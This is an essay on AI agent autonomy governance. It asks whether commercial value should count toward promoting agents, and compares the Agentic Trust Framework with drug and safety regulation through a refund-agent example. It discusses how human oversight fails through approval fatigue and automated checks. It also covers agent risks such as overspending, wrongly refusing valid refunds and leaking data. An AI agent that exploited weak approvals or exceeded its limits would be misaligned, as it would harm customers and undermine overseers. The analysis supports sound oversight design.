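# Should commercial value count toward granting AI agents more autonomy?

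## What is decided when an agent gets more autonomy

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending payments or changing records, to carry out a task. A system that reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order and refunds the money is an agent, while a chatbot that only explains the shop's returns policy is not. An agent's autonomy level is how much it may do before a person must approve, be notified or step in, and anyone who deploys an agent has to set that level. A promotion raises the level, and a demotion lowers it.

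Organisations want to give agents more autonomy largely because human approval takes time and the people who give it must be paid. Some published rules for granting autonomy therefore list commercial value, meaning gain to the organisation that builds or deploys the agent, alongside safety evidence such as tests, audits and incident records. Whether commercial value should be on that list depends first on what changes when an agent gets more autonomy.

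The word "agent" has no standard definition, as Lassiter and Bent point out in *Defining AI Agents* (2026). OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasizes a language model that directs its own steps and tool use. For a decision about autonomy, these differences matter less than which actions the particular system can take and who checks them.

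Autonomy is also separate from ability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can run all day unsupervised, while a far more capable one may have to consult its user before every step. Someone therefore still has to decide whether a more capable model gets more autonomy.

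That choice often happens gradually, without anyone explicitly making it. The Decoder reported, citing Anthropic's data on its coding agent Claude Code, that more experienced users more often let the agent work without manual approval. Among developers who connect directly to Anthropic's models, some form of human oversight covered 87% of the agent's tool calls on simple tasks and 67% on complex ones.

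### Who builds, who deploys and who is affected

The company that builds a model often decides how much autonomy an agent starts with, so one decision can raise autonomy in many workplaces. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that an automated check would replace most approval prompts by default in Claude Code for several subscription plans.

The organisation that deploys an agent connects it to its systems, limits what the agent can access and collects the savings. A retailer that buys access to a model and uses it to handle refunds is a deployer. The retailer knows its customers and fraud problems, which the model's builder does not, but it usually knows less than the builder about how the model behaves under attack.

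An agent's actions also affect people who rarely have any say in how much autonomy it gets. A customer whose refund the agent wrongly refuses loses money, and may never learn that a machine made the decision. When a deployer counts the value of giving the agent more autonomy, it is mostly counting its own gain, while other people bear part of the risk.

### The Agentic Trust Framework

*The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, is a detailed example of a scheme that considers commercial value alongside safety evidence. The Alliance is a not-for-profit organisation that promotes good practice in cloud and AI security. Josh Woodruff, one of its research fellows, wrote the framework and based it on Zero Trust, a security doctrine under which no user or system is trusted by default. An agent starts at the lowest of four levels, which are named after human job titles,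 and earns its way up.

| Level | What the agent may do | Where a person comes in | Example uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Intern | Read data, analyse it and report; change nothing | Continuous oversight | Monitoring security logs, searching documents |
| 2, Junior | Recommend and prepare actions, then carry them out once approved | Approves every action | Drafting customer service replies, preparing purchase orders |
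| 3, Senior | Carry out approved types of action within set limits | Receives notice after the action | Processing customer refunds within limits, reordering stock |
| 4, Principal | Act independently within one domain and pass on unusual cases | Strategic oversight only | Responding to security incidents, managing supply chains |

To move up, an agent must pass five gates, and the conditions tighten with the level it is moving to.

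| Gate | To level 2 | To level 3 | To level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 2 weeks at level 1; availability above 99% | 4 weeks at level 2; accuracy above 95%; availability above 99.5% | 8 weeks at level 3; accuracy above 99%; availability above 99.9% |
| Security validation | Vulnerability assessment; configuration audit | The same, plus penetration testing | The same, plus adversarial testing |
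| Business value | Success metrics; baseline; stakeholder sign-off | The same, plus a return-on-investment calculation | As for level 3 |
| Incident record | No critical incidents | No critical incidents; root causes analysed; fixes verified | As for level 3 |
| Governance sign-off | Technical owner; business owner | The same, plus the security team | The same, plus the risk committee |

Availability is the share of time the agent is up and working. In penetration testing, specialists try to break into the system, and in adversarial testing, they try to make it misbehave. The business value gate starts with measures of success and a baseline, a record of how the work went before, so that the organisation can show a measurable improvement. From level 3, the organisation must also calculate the return on investment, which compares the gain with the cost. The framework sets no minimum return.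 Agents can also lose autonomy, and at level 4 any significant incident triggers automatic demotion.

In the last row of the table, the business owner, who answers for the commercial results, approves every promotion. The security team must sign off only from level 3, and the risk committee only at level 4. The technical and business owners alone can therefore promote an agent to the level where it acts with human approval, although it must have passed a vulnerability assessment and a configuration audit by then. A few days earlier, Jim Reavis, the Alliance's chief executive, had similarly suggested in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2026) that business owner approval might be enough for the lowest level at which a system acts at all, with more senior authority for each level above it. The reasoning is that a person still checks every action at that level, which justifies the lighter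 approval only as long as those checks are real.

Woodruff has a business interest in the framework's adoption. The specification is free, but it refers organisations that want guided implementation, training or certification to MassiveScale.AI, the consultancy Woodruff founded and runs. The Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* (April 2026) reported an agreement to transfer stewardship of the framework to the Alliance's non-profit AI foundation, with Woodruff still leading the framework's development.

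A scheme can give a whole agent one level of autonomy or set levels separately for different actions. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (2026), Lenny Zeltser's guide for security teams, sets a level for each kind of action: reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting. An agent might read records on its own while a person approves everything it spends. Spending has its own level because an agent can use up a budget before anyone checks. Reavis raises the same worry and asks whether any AI should handle financial transactions at his fourth level of autonomy, which has minimal supervision.

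### A refund agent up for promotion

A hypothetical retailer receives 10,000 refund requests a week. Its agent works at level 2, where it reads each request, checks the order and recommends paying or refusing, and a member of staff approves the recommendation before anything happens. The proposal is to move the agent to level 3, where it would act and then notify staff.

The agent has spent four weeks at level 2, and staff have accepted 97% of its recommendations. Auditors have fully reviewed 2,000 of the cases and found no serious error. The agent has had no critical incidents and has met the availability threshold. Full automation, with nobody approving requests in advance, would save the retailer $30,000 a week, or $3 a request. On these figures, the agent passes the framework's performance, incident and business value gates, but it still needs the security validation and the sign-offs.

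The 97% figure should be read carefully because the framework describes the threshold in two ways. Its account of level 2 requires an acceptance rate above 95%, while its performance gate table requires accuracy above 95%. Reviewers can accept recommendations that are wrong, and a reviewer who clicks "approve" on everything will produce an acceptance rate of 100% regardless of the agent's accuracy.

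Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives evidence of how far the two can diverge. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, the same figure as for the refund agent. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) caught it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The study is a limited guide to refunds because the testers were not working on their own projects and Anthropic was arguing for a product change that removed the prompts. But a clerk approving refunds all day faces the same kind of repetition. The Cloud Security Alliance lists approval fatigue among the main risks of level 2, yet lets approvals produced by that fatigue count towards level 3.

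Its one worked example has the same weakness, because the headline figure is again a count of approvals. A healthcare IT team kept an agent at level 1 for two weeks and then at level 2 for four. By the end, staff had approved more than 95% of its recommendations without changes. The team also tracked incidents and review effort, which helps. The retailer's audit is better evidence because somebody worked through each case, though a clean sample only puts an upper limit on how common serious errors are and can't rule them out.

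Staff decline the remaining 3% of recommendations, about 300 a week. Some of those may be matters of taste, and others will be mistakes. At level 2, a mistaken recommendation takes up some of a clerk's time. If the agent were promoted to level 3, the money would go out, or the customer would be refused, before anyone at the retailer had looked, so its mistakes would start reaching people even if it had become no worse.

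### Gate, weight or reason for review

The committee can consider the $30,000 weekly saving in three ways. It can require the retailer to show that the promotion has some value, in addition to meeting every safety condition. It can let a large saving make up for safety evidence that would otherwise be too thin. Or it can accept the saving as a reason to request a review, and review the refund agent before one that would save $300 a week, without letting the saving affect the verdict.

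Suppose the auditors had checked 200 cases instead of 2,000, and the committee thought that was too few. If value is a weight, $30,000 a week might be enough to justify the promotion anyway, and $300,000 would justify it more easily. If value is a gate, neither sum helps, because the retailer has already passed that gate and is now held back by the number of cases checked.

As written, the Agentic Trust Framework makes value one of five gates. An agent must pass all of them, and no rule lets a surplus at one cover a shortfall at another. The framework sets no minimum return, so the organisation only has to show a gain of any size. This fits the Zero Trust idea that an agent earns trust through its behaviour, since revenue is no evidence of how an agent will behave. There is also a sensible case for the gate, because every promotion adds some risk, and an organisation that cannot point to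 any benefit has no reason to take that risk.

This distinction is easy to lose in paraphrase. The third gate originally required measurable positive impact. Gamut's *Agentic Trust Framework (ATF)*, a documentation page for a product that helps organisations govern agents, restates this as a requirement that the agent "delivers value that justifies its autonomy". That wording implies that more autonomy requires more value, and a reader could fairly conclude that enough value justifies any level of autonomy. Gamut still requires an agent to pass the other gates, so the rule is the same, but the new wording presents value more like a weight than the original did.

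A decision to give an agent more autonomy can draw on evidence of both commercial value and safety without trading one against the other. When Anthropic made the case for fewer approval prompts, it reported that business users who had adopted the new mode completed about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a body of code), though early adopters may have been more productive to begin with. It also argued that the automated check matched or outperformed manual review on every safety measure it tested. If that is right, there was no loss of safety for the extra output to offset. The extra output explains why Anthropic wanted the change, but the safety case has to hold without it.

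Even where the rules treat commercial value strictly as a gate, keeping it separate from safety is harder inside a committee. The safety gates require someone to judge whether an incident was critical, whether a penetration test went deep enough, and whether an acceptance rate is an adequate measure of accuracy. By then, the committee has seen a return-on-investment calculation that shows what a delay would cost. If the retailer's security team asks for four more weeks of audits, everyone can work out that the request costs $120,000. The saving is certain enough to go into a budget, but the budget leaves out the harm the audits might prevent. The business owner, whose results improve if the agent gets more autonomy, must also sign the decision.

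This can change the outcome without anyone breaking a rule, because a reviewer only has to settle each doubtful point in the agent's favour. The advice that accompanies the framework also favours approval. Woodruff (2026), in *Every RSAC Keynote Asked the Same Five Questions*, tells security teams to present themselves as "the enabler, not the blocker", arguing that the companies with the strongest governance deploy agents fastest. Woodruff may well mean that security staff should join a project early, which is good advice, but a team whose reputation depends on enabling deployments has a reason to approve them. It is not known how often such pressure changes a verdict. The framework's worked example features an agent that did well, so it doesn't show whether the gates would stop a profitable agent that falls short.

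*The Security Autonomy Matrix* leaves return on investment out of its test for promotion. An agent earns more autonomy through its track record, such as a quarter without wrongly isolating a computer, and one named person answers for the decision. Every grant of autonomy expires on a set date, after which a person must again approve each action until someone renews the grant. Commercial value still has a large influence under such a scheme, because managers choose which work to give an agent and will mostly propose the promotions that pay.

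## Decide which benefits may count

Before the committee can compare the refund agent's benefits with its risks, it has to decide which gains count as benefits. Promoting the agent would save the retailer $30,000 a week on approvals. Customers with valid claims would get their money sooner. Some clerks would escape dull work, and some might lose their jobs.

The risks also fall on different people. The retailer loses money if the agent pays a false claim, and the customer loses money if it refuses a valid one. The $30,000 is a good reason for the retailer to risk its own money, but a much weaker reason to risk a customer's.

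| Who gains | What the promotion would bring | Which risks the gain can justify |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer (commercial value) | $30,000 a week less spent on approvals | Risks to its own money, such as paying false claims |
| Customers who claim refunds (users) | Faster payment of valid claims | Risks to those customers, if they come out ahead as a group |
| Staff and other shoppers (third parties) | Less repetitive work, perhaps lower prices | Risks to the same people, but hardly risks to claimants |
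| The public | Little in this case | Risks that the public shares, if someone answerable to it decides |

The last column is based on the principle that a gain is a good reason to accept a risk when the same people get the gain and bear the risk. Even then, individuals within a group fare differently. One customer gains a little by getting a refund a day early, while another loses the whole sum because the agent refuses a valid claim. Drug regulators face the same difficulty, and the law specifies which benefits they may consider.

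### What counts for a drug or a medical device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a new drug only if it finds the drug safe and effective. Under the FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), a drug counts as safe when its benefits outweigh its risks, since every drug can have side effects. The benefits it lists are medical, such as longer survival, milder symptoms and more convenient dosing. The list does not include the drug's price or the income of the company that applies for approval.

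The FDA weighs these benefits across the whole group the drug is meant for. It may refuse a drug that some patients want if the drug would do more harm than good overall and nobody can tell in advance whom it would help. The agency also considers some harms to other people, such as the risk that someone other than the patient will misuse an opioid painkiller.

The agency accepts more risk when patients have no good alternative than when safer treatments exist. If the retailer's committee reasoned the same way, it would be strict, because customers can already get refunds from the agent and a clerk working together. Promoting the agent would only make those refunds faster.

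According to the Food and Drug Law Institute's *For FDA, Addressing Drug Pricing Is a Matter of Doing Its Job* (2018), no provision of the main US drug statute lets the FDA act or decline to act because of a drug's price. Scott Gottlieb, then the FDA's commissioner, took the same view, as the Commonwealth Fund reported, but said the agency could still help patients by approving generics, which are cheaper copies of existing drugs.

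The European Union excludes commercial value when it weighs a medicine's benefits against its risks. Directive 2001/83/EC, the EU's code on human medicines, defines the risk-benefit balance as an evaluation of a medicine's positive therapeutic effects in relation to its risks to patients' health or public health, so a company's revenue does not count as a benefit. The preamble to Regulation 726/2004, on EU-wide approvals, more explicitly calls for decisions based on quality, safety and efficacy, "to the exclusion of economic and other considerations".

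ISO 14971, an international risk management standard that makers of medical devices follow, defines benefit as a positive effect on a person's health, on patient management or on public health. Its examples include clinical outcomes, quality of life and better diagnosis, according to Criterion Edge, a regulatory writing firm. A manufacturer's profit does not fit this definition, so higher sales cannot justify the risk that remains after a device's safeguards are in place.

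Cost can still enter through the definition of "practicable". The standard calls for a benefit-risk analysis when further risk reduction is not practicable. An annex to the 2007 edition included economic practicability, so a manufacturer could reject a safeguard that would make the device economically unsound. The EU's 2017 device regulation is stricter. It requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, with no exception for expense.

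MEDTEQ's *The risk benefit misdirection*, a blog post on device safety, explains why safeguards should come before benefits. It gives the example of a hearing aid that injures 6% of its users but does far more good than harm. If a software change costing five cents a unit would cut the injury rate to 1%, the hearing aid's benefits don't justify leaving the change out. Cheap safeguards may also exist for the refund agent. A limit on the size of claim it can decide alone would lose little of the saving, and the committee should ask for one before it considers any benefit.

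### Why a separate body judges the price

Someone still has to decide whether a drug is worth its price. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises on whether the National Health Service should pay for a treatment, and a separate regulator licenses it. In February 2022, BioWorld reported that NICE had backed Libmeldy, a gene therapy for a rare disease with a list price of £2,875,000, after a further price cut. The discount changed NICE's advice but not the therapy's medical effects. If one agency judged safety and price together, a discount could make a drug look safer.

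The two decisions also protect different people. A safety decision protects the patients who take the drug, whoever pays for it, while a price decision protects other patients, because money the health service spends on one treatment is no longer available for theirs. According to the National Law Review, pricing in the United States has been a matter for agencies such as the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which pays for drugs through Medicare.

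The retailer could separate the decisions in the same way. Its safety reviewers would judge whether the agent may act without a person's prior approval, and its finance staff would judge whether the promotion is worth the money. The financial decision is easy here but would be harder for an agent that needed expensive monitoring.

### Where other laws let cost in

Laws outside medicine let officials consider cost at different stages. The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set air quality standards that protect public health with an adequate margin of safety. Trucking companies and other industry groups argued that the EPA should consider the cost of its standards. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the Act does not allow the EPA to do this when setting the standards. States may consider cost later,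 when they choose how to meet them.

Congress used a similar approach when it rewrote the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016. The original 1976 law required the EPA to weigh costs when deciding whether a chemical's risk was unreasonable, and then to choose the least burdensome remedy. In 1991, a federal appeals court relied on these requirements to overturn most of the agency's asbestos ban. The judges objected that, for some products, the ban would have cost $200 million to $300 million to save about seven lives over 13 years.

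Under the 2016 law, the EPA first decides, without considering cost, whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk. If the chemical does, the agency must remove that risk, and it considers cost when choosing how. It can also grant temporary exemptions, for example where a restriction would seriously disrupt the national economy. In 2024 the agency banned chrysotile, the only form of asbestos that US companies still imported.

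Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 takes cost into account in defining an employer's duty, which is to protect workers and others "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal had interpreted that phrase in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case under an earlier mining law. An employer may omit a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it would take are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would avert. Suppose a clerk's check costs $3 and prevents an average of $2 of harm to customers. The check would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but the British test would probably still require it, because $3 is not grossly disproportionate to $2.

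| Law | Where cost enters | The refund agent under a similar rule |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act | In choosing how to meet a fixed standard | The committee sets a maximum rate of wrong refusals, and the retailer finds the cheapest way to meet it |
| Toxic Substances Control Act, as amended in 2016 | In choosing a remedy, after the finding on risk | The committee decides whether level 3 is too risky. If so, it picks a remedy, such as having clerks approve refusals only |
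| Health and Safety at Work etc. Act | From the start, with the balance tilted towards safety | Clerks keep approving requests unless $3 a request is grossly disproportionate to the harm they prevent |

These laws mainly concern the cost of precautions, whereas the retailer has presented its $30,000 as a gain. The two are the same money here, because the retailer would save what it now spends on a safeguard, the clerks' approval. Calling the $30,000 a cost is more useful because it leads the committee to ask how much harm the safeguard prevents and whether a cheaper one would work as well, whereas a gain sounds like a reason to promote the agent.

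### The FDA's priority vouchers

In June 2025 the FDA announced a programme that gives economic aims a role in drug review. The FDA promises a company that receives a Commissioner's National Priority Voucher a decision in one or two months. Grail Sipes, a former FDA official, explains in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Hazards Ahead for FDA's Drug Review Process* (2026) that the usual target is six or ten months after the FDA accepts an application. Marty Makary, the commissioner who started the programme, valued a voucher at more than $100 million.

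The FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* page lists five priorities that can qualify a drug. Three concern health: public health crises, innovative therapies and unmet medical needs. The other two, domestic manufacturing and affordability, are largely economic. Affordability was a late addition, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA opens national priority fast track, offering 2-month reviews*.

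The FDA offers companies profit as a reward for serving the five priorities, but does not count that profit as a priority itself. The people who benefit do not always take the drug under review. Turow (2026), in *New FDA Approach to Drug Prices Adds Uncertainty to Drug Approval Process*, notes that a company could earn a voucher for one product by cutting the prices of others. Two companies did so by lowering prices on GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity, in return for faster reviews of pending products. Patients on the older drugs got the lower prices, while patients who would take the new ones bore any risk from a hurried review.

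Officially, a voucher affects only the speed of review. An FDA fact sheet states that receiving one "does not impact the likelihood of approval", and voucher drugs must meet the same legal requirements as any others. Some events support this. In January 2026 Reuters reported that the agency had delayed two voucher reviews after its scientists raised concerns about safety and efficacy. One of the drugs was bitopertin, Disc Medicine's treatment for a rare blood disease. Fierce Biotech's *FDA rejects Disc's rare disease drug despite commissioner's voucher* explained that the FDA later rejected it because the main trial measured a stand-in for patients' health instead of their health itself. BioSpace's *Disc's FDA Rejection Raises Questions About Commissioner's Vouchers* reported that the decision took four months and rested on information the agency had when it awarded the voucher.

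Other evidence suggests that the vouchers changed more than the timetable. *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns* (Perrone, 2026) draws on interviews with seven current or recently departed FDA staff, who described the review of an obesity pill from Eli Lilly, one of the companies that had agreed to price cuts. FDA staff normally have 60 days to check that an application is complete. Lilly asked for one week, and the two sides agreed on two weeks. One person involved said that key data on the pill's chemistry appeared to be missing, and that a senior official told reviewers they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound.

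The FDA has since approved the pill. The claim about missing data comes from one anonymous person, and nobody has shown that a normal review would have ended differently. But reviewers need some of that time to find problems. Aaron Kesselheim, a professor at Harvard Medical School, told Perrone that the FDA cannot do the same detailed review in one or two months. If Kesselheim is right, a shorter review can lead the FDA to approve a drug it would otherwise have refused, even if the official standard stays the same.

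The programme also changed who took part in the scientific judgement. The FDA's *FAQs* describe a council that makes non-binding recommendations and leaves approval to the agency's specialist centres. Perrone, however, reported that senior officials decided approvals by a vote in which staff reviewers had no say.

An FDA memo from June 2026 confirms that the council voted on matters such as benefits and risks. The memo concerns Tzield, a diabetes drug that came before the council three times. The acting head of the FDA's drug centre objected each time and then told the reviewers, who unanimously favoured approval, that she could not approve it. After she left the agency, her successor sided with the reviewers. Approval came nearly two months after the April target, according to Fierce Pharma's *Sanofi, once on FDA course for speedy approval, gains late expansion*. The case shows that a programme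 meant to speed up reviews can also give senior officials a bigger part in them. It is not evidence that economic aims get drugs approved, because Tzield qualified on unmet medical need and the intervention went against approval.

The programme's future is uncertain. McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, counted 22 vouchers and 12 approvals by November 2026, with no new vouchers since Makary left in May. Reuters reported that the FDA had shelved the programme, but the health department disputes this. Career scientists again oversee the timing of the nine remaining reviews.

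The evidence so far shows that economic aims changed which drugs got a fast review and how at least one review ran. It does not show that they changed a verdict, and a sample of 22 drugs with no comparison group could hardly show whether they did. The retailer runs a similar risk if it lets the $30,000 move its agent up the review queue. The earlier review is harmless if the security team still gets as much time for testing as it would for an agent that saves $300 a week.

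### The case for counting commercial value

Companies earn much of their money by giving people something they want. Someone who pays $20 for a service presumably values it at $20 or more, so revenue is a rough minimum for what users gain. Revenue is also easy to look up, while many of the benefits of AI agents are hard to measure.

This argument fits the refund agent poorly because the $30,000 is a saving, not revenue, and no customer has chosen to pay for a refund without a clerk. Competition might turn part of the saving into lower prices, but the committee could only guess how much. The committee would do better to measure how much sooner claimants get their money. Revenue is better evidence when people pay for an agent to handle their own affairs, such as email, because they take on much of the risk themselves.

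Price can also matter to users. A post on HealthWorks Collective, a health policy blog, describes a hypothetical drug that is 90% as good as the best treatment at 10% of the cost. A patient who cannot afford the best treatment would be better off with the cheaper drug, and a regulator that ignores price would miss this. The committee can count a lower price as a benefit to users without counting the company's profit. If the retailer charged for returns and promised to cut the charge once the agent was promoted, the committee would count that cut, but it would not count an unspecified hope of lower prices.

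Delay also harms people. When the FDA takes longer than it needs to approve a good drug, some patients suffer or die without it. According to McGovern, the vouchers brought several approvals forward by eight months or more. Delaying the refund agent's autonomy would mainly hurt the retailer. Four more weeks of audits would cost it $120,000, while customers would wait for their refunds as they do now. The argument against delay is much stronger for an agent that spots cancers doctors have missed, but there delay mainly harms patients. The committee can count preventing that harm as a user benefit, whatever the agent earns for the hospital.

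A ban on considering money may also hide its influence. Scientists have not found a level of ozone that is safe for everyone, so the EPA has to accept some risk when it sets a standard, and cost may influence how much. In 2011, ten years after the Supreme Court's decision, President Obama asked the agency to withdraw a stricter ozone standard, citing the need to reduce regulatory burdens while the economy recovered. The retailer's committee will know about the $30,000 saving even if the rules forbid counting it. It should therefore record the figure and who calculated it, so that others can check it and see whether it influenced the decision. But the committee can disclose the saving without letting it offset a risk to customers.

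### The case against

The people who profit from an agent may not be the ones it harms. Many economists would reply that a change is worthwhile if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers. The usual version of this test, named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, does not require the winners to pay, so a customer whom the agent wrongly denied a refund may get nothing.

Actually compensating customers is a better answer. The retailer could recheck a sample of refusals each week and pay the customers it had wronged, with something extra for their trouble. It would then bear some of the cost of the agent's mistakes, and the saving left after those payments would be a fairer measure of the promotion's value. This works for a lost $50 if the retailer finds the mistake, but not for customers outside the sample who never complain, or for harm that money cannot easily repair, such as a leak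 of customers' bank details.

Some commercial value comes from harming users. When the agent wrongly refuses a $50 refund, the retailer is $50 better off, at least until the customer complains or shops elsewhere. If the retailer measured the agent's value by the fall in total refund costs, an agent that refused more valid claims would look more valuable in the short run. The $30,000 figure avoids this problem because it includes only the cost of approvals.

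The retailer's business owner wants the agent promoted and also controls the estimate of its value. The owner can decide whether to subtract the cost of audits, complaints and reading the agent's notices, and people with money at stake tend to resolve such doubts in their own favour. This objection is weaker than it looks, because outsiders can check the estimate. The FDA checks the evidence that drug sponsors supply on their own products, and finance staff from outside the refunds department could check the $30,000 estimate in the same way.

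Scale would still be a problem even with checking. If the retailer handled 100,000 requests a week instead of 10,000, the agent would save $300,000, but at the same error rate it would also wrong ten times as many customers. A committee that let savings make up for weak safety evidence would be most lenient with the agents that could harm the most people.

The $30,000 can still justify risks to the retailer's own money, and it can be the deciding factor between safeguards that protect customers equally well. To justify a risk to customers, the retailer has to show what those customers would gain, and so far it can offer them only faster refunds.

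## Set minimum safety requirements first

Faster refunds may justify some risk to customers, but the committee should decide how much risk is too much before it considers the benefit. A minimum safety requirement is a condition that an agent must meet however large the benefit. Suppose the committee allows the refund agent at most five serious errors a week, such as refusing a plainly valid claim. If the retailer cannot show that the agent keeps to that limit, the agent stays at level 2, whether the promotion would save $300 a week or $300,000.

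An agent within the limit may still make three or four serious errors a week. The benefits may justify this residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. The committee might reasonably accept a few wrong refusals, which the retailer can correct later, in return for paying thousands of customers faster.

Good results in several areas can hide a dangerous one unless each area has its own limit. In *AURA*, Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025) propose rating an agent's action from 0 to 1 on several kinds of risk, such as privacy and fairness, and combining the ratings into a weighted average out of 100. Under their sample thresholds, an action that scores below 30 goes ahead without a person's approval. An action that scores 0.1 on nine risks and 1 on a tenth, all equally weighted, would average 19 and go ahead. Satta Chiris and Mishra also measure how unevenly the risk is spread,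 and they recommend a review when one or two risks dominate. A minimum requirement for each severe risk would stop the action regardless of its average.

Any limit can look arbitrary. If five serious errors a week are tolerable, a sixth is hardly a disaster, and some benefit must be large enough to make up for it. The committee can partly answer this objection by considering benefits when it sets the limit. A hospital could tolerate more errors from an agent that finds cancers doctors miss than a retailer could from one that speeds up refunds. But the committee should not reopen the limit after it has seen the agent's results, because by then it also knows how much money it would lose by refusing the agent more autonomy.

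A limit can also be too strict. If the current process, in which a clerk approves every recommendation, refuses 20 valid claims a week, blocking an agent that would refuse only eight leaves customers worse off. Auditors should therefore also measure the current process's errors before the committee sets the limit.

### The order used for medical devices

Medical device manufacturers consider benefit last. Under ISO 14971, the risk management standard for devices, a manufacturer first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then identifies the hazards and reduces the risks, preferably by changing the design to eliminate the hazards. If that is impossible, it adds protective measures such as alarms, and it relies on warnings and training only for the risks that are left. If the remaining risk is still above the acceptable level and further reduction is not practicable, the manufacturer may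 consider whether the device's medical benefits, which exclude its own profit, outweigh that risk.

The retailer could follow the same order. It could first design the agent to pay claims alone but not refuse them, so that a clerk still sees every case in which a customer might lose money. It could then add an alarm that stops the agent if its decisions suddenly change, and tell customers that a machine decided their claim and how to appeal. Auditors would count the remaining errors before the committee considered how much sooner customers get their money.

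ISO 14971 is more lenient than a minimum requirement because it allows benefits to justify a risk above the level the manufacturer first called acceptable. The committee has little reason to make such exceptions, because customers can already get refunds without the promotion.

### What 2,000 clean audits can show

The limit of five serious errors in 10,000 requests is a rate of 0.05%. Auditors have checked 2,000 of the agent's cases and found no serious errors. This doesn't show that the agent is comfortably within the limit, because an agent with an error rate of exactly 0.05% makes one serious error in 2,000 cases on average and has a 37% chance of making none.

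A short calculation gives the highest error rate that the audits leave plausible. If the agent makes a serious error in a fraction *p* of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance that *n* randomly chosen cases contain no serious error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the value of *p* that would make a clean sample only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

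*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Dividing three by the number of clean audits gives approximately the 95% upper bound on the error rate, a shortcut known as the rule of three. For 2,000 clean audits, the bound is 3/2,000, or 0.15%, which is 15 serious errors a week at the retailer's volume. The agent may be making far fewer, or none, but the audits cannot rule out 15 at 95% confidence. To lower the bound to five a week, the retailer needs 3/0.0005, or about 6,000 clean audits.

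The last column of the table gives the chance that the audits would find no serious errors by an agent that makes ten a week, twice the limit.

| Audits, all clean | 95% upper bound | Serious errors a week at that rate | Chance that an agent at twice the limit gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 150 | 82% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 15 | 14% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 5 | 0.2% |

The retailer may be able to get the other 4,000 audits without running the agent longer. The agent handled about 40,000 requests during its four weeks at level 2, and auditors checked 2,000 of them. If the retailer kept full records and has not changed the agent since, auditors can draw 4,000 more cases at random from the rest.

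Requiring a sample with no serious errors often fails good agents. An agent that makes 2.5 serious errors a week, half the limit, has only about a 22% chance of passing 6,000 audits. If auditors find one serious error in 6,000 audits, the upper bound rises to about eight a week, and the retailer would need roughly 9,500 audits with only that one error to bring it back to five. The committee should fix the number of audits and the pass mark in advance. If the retailer can keep adding audits until the result looks good, the 95% figure no longer holds.

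The calculation also assumes that auditors catch every serious error. If they catch only four in five, 2,000 audits provide as much evidence as 1,600 perfect ones, and the bound rises to about 19 a week.

### Why staff acceptance is not accuracy

The 97% acceptance rate adds little to this evidence, since tired clerks may approve wrong recommendations.

An agent's acceptance rate can also understate its quality. Clerks may decline a sound recommendation because they would have offered store credit instead. The auditors' random sample of 2,000 cases should have included about 60 recommendations that staff declined, and the auditors found no serious error among them. So most of the 300 recommendations that staff decline each week probably involve minor mistakes or matters of taste.

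Even a true accuracy rate would be the wrong measure for limiting serious errors, because it counts underpaying a refund by a dollar the same as refusing a valid claim. The Agentic Trust Framework's 95% threshold would allow 500 wrong decisions a week at this retailer, and all 500 could be serious.

To measure accuracy, auditors should decide each case from the original documents before they see what the agent recommended. The retailer can also check those decisions against later events, such as successful appeals and payments that turn out to be fraudulent.

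### Rare, severe harms need other evidence

Counting errors is a poor way to measure rare, severe harms. Suppose the agent would expose customers' bank details once in a million refund requests. At 10,000 requests a week, that would happen about once every two years. To show by sampling that the rate is no higher, the retailer would need three million requests without an exposure, which would take nearly six years.

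Limiting what the agent can do is quicker. An agent with no access to bank details cannot leak them, however it behaves, and an engineer can confirm this by inspecting its permissions. Security testers can attack the agent instead of waiting for a criminal to do it. A drill can show how quickly staff can stop the agent and recover payments.

A safety case brings such evidence together in a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists claims that could go into one for an AI model: the model cannot do the harmful task, monitoring would catch it in time, or the model lacks the access it would need. The claim about access suits the retailer best because it depends least on how the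 model behaves.

| Minimum requirement | Evidence that would meet it | Position today |
|---|---|---|
| At most five serious errors a week | About 6,000 clean audits | 2,000 clean audits |
| No access to customers' bank details | Inspection of the agent's permissions | Awaiting the security validation |
| Attackers cannot divert a customer's refund | Penetration and adversarial tests | Awaiting the security validation |
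| Staff can stop the agent and correct its mistakes | A timed drill | Not yet run |

### Why tests of agents prove less than drug trials

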